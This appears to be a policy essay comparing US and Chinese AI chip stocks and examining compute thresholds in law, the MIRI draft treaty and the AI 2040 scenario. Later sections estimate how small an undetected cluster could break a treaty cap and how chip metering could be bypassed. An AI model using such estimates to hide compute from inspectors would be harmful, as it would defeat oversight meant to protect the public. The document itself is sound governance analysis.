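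Counting chips instead of computing power makes Chinese production look much bigger. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.1 million high-end AI chips in 2026, more than double the 2025 number and about 13% of the world market. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but with less than 4% of the total computing power, because each Huawei chip is much slower. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. A Chinese owner would have trouble finding a better chip at home than an H100, which an American owner may see as due for replacement soon.

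The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor in an AI chip. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it depends on Chinese-made memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as China could supply, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Electricity is one of China's advantages. TIME reports that China has produced more energy than the United States since 2010 and that its AI developers are short of chips rather than energy. Chinese data centres therefore have less need than American ones to save power by replacing old chips.

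### Training, everyday use and research

A country's total number of AI chips is a poor guide to whether it could train the largest model. The best public evidence on this comes from Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, company disclosures and other clues to estimate that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% as many as SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. The largest in August 2024 had 80,000, according to Epoch AI, so Horinger is about 27 months behind in size. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 in early 2028. If the size of the world's largest AI data centre keeps doubling every seven months, the largest will have about 5 million by then, and Horinger will have less than 3% as many.

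Smuggled chips may add little to China's largest training runs because many different owners bought them in small lots. One reseller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Some alleged schemes were far larger. Prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting servers that, by Epoch AI's estimate, contained about 141,000 H100-equivalents. If one Chinese buyer had received them all, the resulting cluster would have been faster than Horinger, but nobody has shown publicly where they went.

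Rented chips could matter more for training. Zakaria doubted this because signals take time to travel between China and a foreign data centre. A reader answered that this delay shouldn't prevent training, which seems right because the chips exchange data mainly with one another inside the data centre, and the developers in China only have to send instructions and collect results. The reader thought China's restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

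For everyday use of AI, scattered chips are nearly as good as concentrated ones, so the national ratio of about seven to one is more informative. But counting in H100-equivalents can badly understate China's older purchases. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because Nvidia cut their arithmetic speed. Yet an H20 reads from memory slightly faster than an H100. When memory speed is the limit, as it often is when a model generates text, those H20s can do about as much as 1.8 million H100s, eight times the usual count. The lawful part of China's stock may therefore matter more for running models than the smuggled part.

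Revenue is a rough measure of how much AI work each side sells. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a comparison in which China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Chinese companies charge less, so their share of the work is probably higher than their share of the revenue.

A laboratory testing new training methods needs to run many medium-sized experiments, and a few hundred or a few thousand chips are enough for each. For this research it can use only the chips left over after serving its customers. If a laboratory has 100,000 H100-equivalents and its customers need 60,000, it has 40,000 left for research. Another 20,000 smuggled chips would then raise its total by 20% but the amount available for research by 50%. National totals don't show this effect, and they overstate what any one laboratory can use. Epoch AI points out that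 the leading American laboratories don't use most of the world's AI computing power. Even so, OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 came close to the total for everyone in mainland China.

### What the gap between models says about chips

The best Chinese models are much closer to the best American ones than one might expect from these ratios. TIME gives an average lag of seven months. At the start of December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind on the index that Raschka used, though private tests give longer lags.

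The earlier formula shows how large a lag to expect from hardware alone. Colossus 2 is about 14 times as fast as Horinger. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, that ratio corresponds to

ln 14 / (ln 5 + ln 3) ≈ 0.97 years,

or nearly 12 months. For an actual lag of three to seven months, Chinese developers would need to get roughly three to seven times as much out of each operation as American ones do. They may have better methods, or they may be learning from the outputs of American models. American companies may also put a smaller part of their largest sites into any one model. The lag in models is therefore a poor guide to the difference in chips, and a narrow lag doesn't show that the chips are irrelevant.

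Critics of export controls see the narrow gap as evidence that the controls have failed. They also argue that the controls have created a protected market for Huawei, cost American companies revenue that could have paid for research, and encouraged smuggling. The *Financial Times* found that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China during the few months of the H20 ban, which supports the claim about smuggling. Tom's Hardware reports that Bernstein's analysts expect Nvidia's share of China's market to fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years. This is only partly due to American controls, because the Chinese government is also pushing companies to buy domestic chips. It restricted imports of the H20 after the US government had agreed to allow them, so looser American rules might not have won the market back.

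Supporters reply that China's progress should be compared with what it would have achieved with as many chips as it wanted. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that the H200 is far better for training than any other chip available in China, and cites DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs only 60% as well as an H100. The arithmetic supports them, since one million H200s would add about a million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei is likely to make in all of 2026 and more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled into China through 2025. A government that worries about the existing stock should worry at least as much about new sales on that scale.

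The export controls have probably limited the amount of AI work China can do more than the quality of its best models. Whether that justified their drawbacks depends partly on which of the two matters more in the competition, and nobody can observe how the last four years would have gone without the controls.

### Whether second place is enough

Competition may also have absolute thresholds. The most discussed is AI that can do AI research without human help. Some expect the first country to reach it to pull away so quickly that second place is worthless. Others think a country that gets there somewhat later will still have nearly everything it needs.

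Suppose the leader automates research six months before its rival and then makes progress five times as fast as before. By the time the rival automates its own research, the leader has made two and a half years' worth of progress at the old speed. If the rival then speeds up just as much, it stays six months behind, but the gap in capability is five times what a six-month lead used to produce. The rival would finish a task with a fixed requirement, such as designing a drug, six months after the leader, but it may lose every time in a contest where the better system wins.

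The rival may not speed up as much, because automated researchers run on chips. A simple assumption is that research speed grows with the square root of computing power. With a seventh of the leader's chips, the rival would then make about 1.9 years' worth of progress a year while the leader made five. A year after automating research, the rival would be 5.6 years' worth of progress behind. Without its smuggled chips, it would make only about 1.5 years' worth of progress a year and be 6.0 years' worth behind. So the smuggled chips would speed up China's research by more than a fifth but hardly change how far it trails the United States. The real numbers could be very different, since a country doesn't pool all its chips in one laboratory and experiments may take time that extra chips can't save.

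The value of second place depends on what the leader can do during its lead that the rival can't later undo. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, but coming second was enough for deterrence because even a small number of bombs made attacking it very dangerous. AI could be different if the leader could use it to disable its rival's weapons or data centres without starting a war. In that case, a lead of a few months might be decisive, and a larger one would be safer for the country that holds it. If the leader couldn't do this, China could keep its nuclear deterrent even with AI that was years behind.

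A very large lead can also be dangerous for the country that has it. Klumpp and Hensing describe American superiority as arguably the best way to deter China from using force. But a government that expects second place to be worthless has a reason to act before the lead grows that large, by stealing models, sabotaging data centres or starting a crisis over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. In the invented example, B could avoid the danger by refusing a trade deal, but American laboratories can pull ahead without China's agreement.

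## Fixed and moving thresholds in rules

Governments that regulate AI by computing power have to write a number into the rule, and then decide whether to change it as AI improves. Suppose a rule covers training runs above R FLOP, and officials change R at a yearly rate r. Algorithms improve at rate a, so after t years a developer can stay just below the line and still have effective compute of

R·exp((r + a)t).

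If the threshold rises as fast as the frontier's training compute, it covers only the leading developers and old chips fall outside it, so the rule applies the relative measure. If the threshold falls as fast as algorithms improve (r = −a), it stays at one level of capability and covers more holders each year, which fits the absolute measure. A fixed FLOP threshold is between the two: it covers more developers over time, but the models below it also become more capable.

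The table starts all three rules at 10^25 FLOP and assumes that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold.

| Threshold | A100s needed to cross it in 100 days, now | After one year | After three years | Effective compute allowed below it after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises fivefold a year | 9,300 | 46,000 | 1.2 million | 3.4 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Stays fixed | 9,300 | 9,300 | 9,300 | 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP |
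| Falls threefold a year | 9,300 | 3,100 | 340 | 10^25 FLOP |

The 10,000 A100s from the earlier examples can only barely cross the threshold at the start. If the threshold rose, they would be below it within a month. If it fell, regulators would soon have to watch people who own a few hundred old chips. The threshold wouldn't have to fall so fast if much of the progress helps only large training runs, as Forethought suggests.

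### Thresholds in European and American law

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. About 20 models appeared to exceed the threshold at the end of 2024, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025). The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in April 2026, when *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed it.

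The Act sets a fixed compute threshold to identify models with "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, take this to mean the most advanced models at any given time, so the Commission would have to raise the threshold as the frontier advances. The Act allows this but gives no formula for it. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26, which would still be only a fifth of the estimated compute for Grok 4.

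The current EU threshold already misses some strong models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which slightly outscored Grok 4, took only a little over half the threshold amount of compute to train. The Commission can designate such a model by a separate decision, so models below the threshold aren't necessarily exempt.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model. Developers who exceeded it had to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety test results. The order also set a reporting threshold for computing clusters at 10^20 operations a second, the capacity of about 100,000 H100s or 320,000 A100s. The 10,000 A100s would reach 3% of that threshold.

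President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before the release of xAI's Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, counting only notable models that developers announce publicly. On that projection, the order's threshold would have covered much of the industry within a few years, though it covered no developers when the government set it.

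In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which used the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have applied only to models that also cost more than $100 million to train. That condition would have worked like a slowly rising threshold, since $100 million buys more computation each year. An earlier draft would instead have covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024, however little compute the newer model needed. If algorithmic progress cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, that threshold would have fallen to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP by 2026, close to the EU's threshold. In September 2025, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which uses a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

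Heim and Koessler also describe a threshold that moves automatically, such as a tenth of the largest training run so far. If Grok 4 is the largest, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Once a new run broke that record, growth of fivefold a year would take the threshold past 10^26 in about five months. Such a rule doesn't need repeated political decisions, but regulators have to know the size of the largest run, which most companies don't publish. One company could also free its rivals from the rule by training a much bigger model, even though the rivals' models would be just as dangerous as before.

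### Reasons to raise or lower a threshold

Heim and Koessler's main reason for lowering a threshold is algorithmic progress, which may let models below the threshold do what only models above it could do before. They treat the speed of this progress as an upper limit on how fast the threshold needs to fall. If defences improve, a given capability may do less harm, and the threshold could stay where it is or even rise. On this view, the aim is to keep risk constant, and risk depends on attackers and defenders as well as on the model.

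Better knowledge is a reason to raise a threshold. Regulators set cautious thresholds partly because they don't know what new models can do. If tests show that models just above the threshold are harmless, regulators can stop watching them. Raising the threshold can also save the government work. As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, universities and start-ups cross a fixed threshold, and the government has to oversee all of them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes the 10^26 threshold as meant to rise so that it would affect only a few systems.

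These reasons conflict, since algorithmic progress makes models below the threshold more dangerous and also brings more small developers within reach of it. Cheaper chips, by contrast, let more people train a model with 10^25 FLOP but don't change what such a model can do. Heim and Koessler therefore point out that a government that raises the threshold because chips have become cheaper accepts more risk in exchange for less paperwork. That may be sensible, but the government should be aware of the added risk when it decides.

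A wrongly set threshold does less damage if it is used only to select models for closer review. Heim and Koessler want thresholds used this way, and test results used to choose each model's safeguards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that lawmakers plan to update the threshold's value and, if necessary, replace the metric.

FLOP may become a worse metric because developers can also improve a model without more training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an existing model, for example by distillation, can reduce the training compute needed by up to about tenfold. Using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute for each answer can make up for about a hundredfold less training. Reusing a model suits holders of old chips particularly well, but using more compute per answer suits them only when they need a few good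 answers, since it uses up their inference capacity.

Neither a fixed nor a moving threshold works if the regulator never learns about the training run. Ansari found that Europe, the United States and the UK had all relied on compute figures reported by developers, with no independent way to check them. The owner of a smuggled cluster won't report its compute, whether the threshold rises or falls.

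### A fixed cap in a draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty meant to cover those owners too. Under it, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the development of AI far more capable than people. The researchers, who work at MIRI, think such an AI would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with present methods. They acknowledge that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist yet.

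The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring above 10^22. For models that already exist, it bans further training above 10^23 FLOP. They set the 10^24 cap below the frontier (training DeepSeek-V3 had already taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP) to leave a margin for better algorithms.

The treaty would also require governments to find every cluster with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s and put it under monitoring within 120 days. Chips on separate sites would count as one cluster if they worked together. Older chips can reach the memory limit while staying under the speed limit, as 16 A100s with 80 gigabytes each do. Forty of these A100s, enough to hold one copy of Kimi K3, would need monitoring even though they are slower than 16 H100s.

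Scher and colleagues reject the idea that governments can skip old chips because new ones will soon outnumber them. They write that "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips". The cap shows why. At 40% utilisation, the number of H100s that could break it in 100 days is

10^24 / (10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 290.

The same job would take about 930 A100s. With 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, as the draft assumes, about 120 H100s would be enough. At the draft's estimated 2025 price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, 290 H100s would cost about $9 million. Renting 930 A100s for 100 days at late-2025 prices would cost $3 million. The 10,000 A100s could exceed the cap in nine days.

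A cluster of 290 H100-equivalents is big enough to break the treaty's central rule and may be small enough to escape notice. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. If a search found 99% of the smuggled chips in China, the 4,500 that might remain could make up almost five clusters of 930 A100s, each equivalent to about 290 H100s.

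A fixed cap also allows more capable models if algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, so the clusters that inspectors must find would shrink at the same rate. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that could stay unmonitored, perform about 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP in 100 days with 16-bit numbers. After 2.6 years of threefold annual progress, the same 100-day run could match what 10^24 FLOP achieves today. This would take 1.3 years at tenfold annual progress and 6.4 years at the 1.57-fold rate from Patel and Han's small experiments.

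For this reason, the treaty would also restrict research on better training methods. If the restrictions worked, a would be close to zero, and the fixed cap would hold capability roughly constant. Scher and colleagues expect this to be possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. This is the hardest part of the plan to believe, because a new idea can be sent by email and is harder to detect than a cluster, which needs power and cooling.

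The lower limit, on further training of existing models, has a more immediate problem. The draft says a forbidden run on unmonitored chips would be impractical because 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But by the same assumptions they would reach the lower limit of 10^23 in 73 days, so someone who has downloaded a strong open-weight model could break that limit with a cluster that the treaty lets them keep unmonitored. The treaty's technical body could reduce the maximum size of an unmonitored cluster to eight H100s, as the draft mentions, but that would only double the time.

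### A rising ceiling in AI 2040

*AI 2040*, a scenario the nonprofit AI Futures Project published as a recommendation in July 2026, would also have the United States and China control AI chips together, but it would let legal training runs keep growing. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the scenario would delay superintelligence until 2040, in the hope that the world would be ready by then.

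Each government would keep AI chips in data centres that the other could inspect. They would raise a shared ceiling on capabilities step by step, then pause in the mid-2030s, when AI would be about as capable as the most brilliant people. Most of the improvement before then would come from larger training runs, while the governments tried to slow algorithmic progress.

This reverses the usual worry about large training runs, and the earlier formula for the lag shows why. A hidden cluster gains nothing from more compute at the inspected sites, but it may gain from better algorithms. If each year compute grows fivefold, algorithms improve threefold and 5% of the cluster's old chips fail, the cluster advances as much in a year as the frontier does in 4.6 months. If algorithms improved only 1.2-fold a year and the other rates stayed the same, it would advance as much in a year as the frontier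 would in about 0.9 months.

Under the MIRI treaty, by contrast, hidden chips don't fall behind the largest legal training runs, because the limit on those runs is fixed. An undetected owner of 930 A100s could match the largest permitted run in 100 days, and an owner of 10,000 could use ten times as much compute in the same time. Holding everyone else back more firmly increases the advantage each hidden chip gives its owner.

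AI 2040 therefore tolerates some missing chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by one of the scenario's contributors, says that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. AI Futures Project calculates that a country would need more than a decade to reach runaway AI progress with the other 1.5%. That share is small, but in absolute terms it would be 30,000 of the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents in China at the end of 2025, enough to perform 10^24 FLOP in less than a day.

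The ten-year estimate also depends on keeping algorithmic progress slow, and the plan would require developers to publish their research. Publication would help the two countries trust each other, but it would also give a hidden project every new method without theft. If a researcher found a much more efficient way to train models, the hidden project might catch up years earlier than estimated. The plan is safer if most new methods work well only at very large scale, which is plausible for past progress but uncertain for future progress.

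Ordinary computers could become a problem too. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that a government couldn't secretly use 5–10% of the world's computers for a training project. The plan suggests setting tradable production limits or making chips that can't train AI if consumer hardware production were on course to double.

### Registering, buying back, retrofitting or ignoring old chips

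Registration would cost the least per chip for large, lawful owners, who already keep inventories. The draft treaty would require the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips in each covered cluster, with an update every 90 days and two weeks' notice before any move. Inspectors could leave a big data centre where it is, but might have to move smaller clusters into shared buildings, where the owners could still use them remotely. The main drawbacks are the demands on inspectors' time, some disruption and the risk of exposing commercial or military secrets.

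How small a cluster must be registered depends on whether the government measures risk in relative or absolute terms. A government that only wants to know who might rival the frontier could set a high threshold, such as the old American one of 10^20 operations a second, and raise it over time. Nearly all small owners would then not have to register. A government that wants to enforce a 10^24 cap would need to find clusters of about 290 H100s, and smaller ones as algorithms improve. Many customers of smugglers reportedly ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, so the government would have to investigate a large number of modest buyers, most of whom have good reasons to lie.

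A buy-back might persuade some owners to give up their chips. A100s rented for $1.35 an hour in late 2025, or about $11,800 a year if rented continuously. Paying one year's rent for each of the roughly 900,000 A100s sold in 2022 and 2023 would cost $10.6 billion, and owners who expected several more years of use would want more. The draft treaty has no buy-back scheme, though it notes that the US government must pay compensation if it takes private property for public use.

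The price of old chips depends on the relative measure, because rents fall when newer chips do the same work more cheaply, but the danger depends on the absolute measure. Buying back old chips therefore gets cheaper each year while each chip can do more harm, so a government that waits for a lower price risks someone using the chips first. A government worried only about its lead over rivals would waste money on a buyback, unless those rivals are short of chips. The most dangerous owners are also the least likely to sell. A buyback would mostly attract companies that were about to scrap their chips anyway, so a trade-in for new, tracked chips might work better than cash.

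Retrofitting means adding controls to a chip that is already in use. Ansari notes that H100s already have counters for their operations. These could help when owners cooperate, but they were designed for debugging, and owners can access them through the chip's built-in software. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, then another four years to get it into enough chips. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful and think governments could retrofit old chips in one to two years if they already knew where the chips were. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the cluster needed to match what 10^24 FLOP achieves today would shrink from 930 A100s to about 100 during a two-year wait.

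A cheaper retrofit is to replace the fast cables between servers, which large training runs depend on, with slow ones. The owner could still run models but would struggle to train large ones. This suits a treaty against new frontier models, but it would do little to prevent catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, where the danger comes from inference. Like metering, it is justified on the absolute measure for owners who have agreed to inspection, and does nothing about chips nobody has found.

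Ignoring old chips does no harm at first. The relative measure justifies ignoring them when the harm comes from being ahead, the legal frontier is still growing, and the untracked chips are a small share of what a rival has. This justification fails under a treaty that freezes the frontier, and it is weak for China, where smuggled and older foreign chips made up about half of the domestic total at the end of 2025.

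The absolute measure can also justify ignoring some chips, when a harm takes so little computing power that no register could prevent it. The money needed to search for every set of 40 A100s would probably prevent more harm if governments spent it helping hospitals and water companies install security updates.
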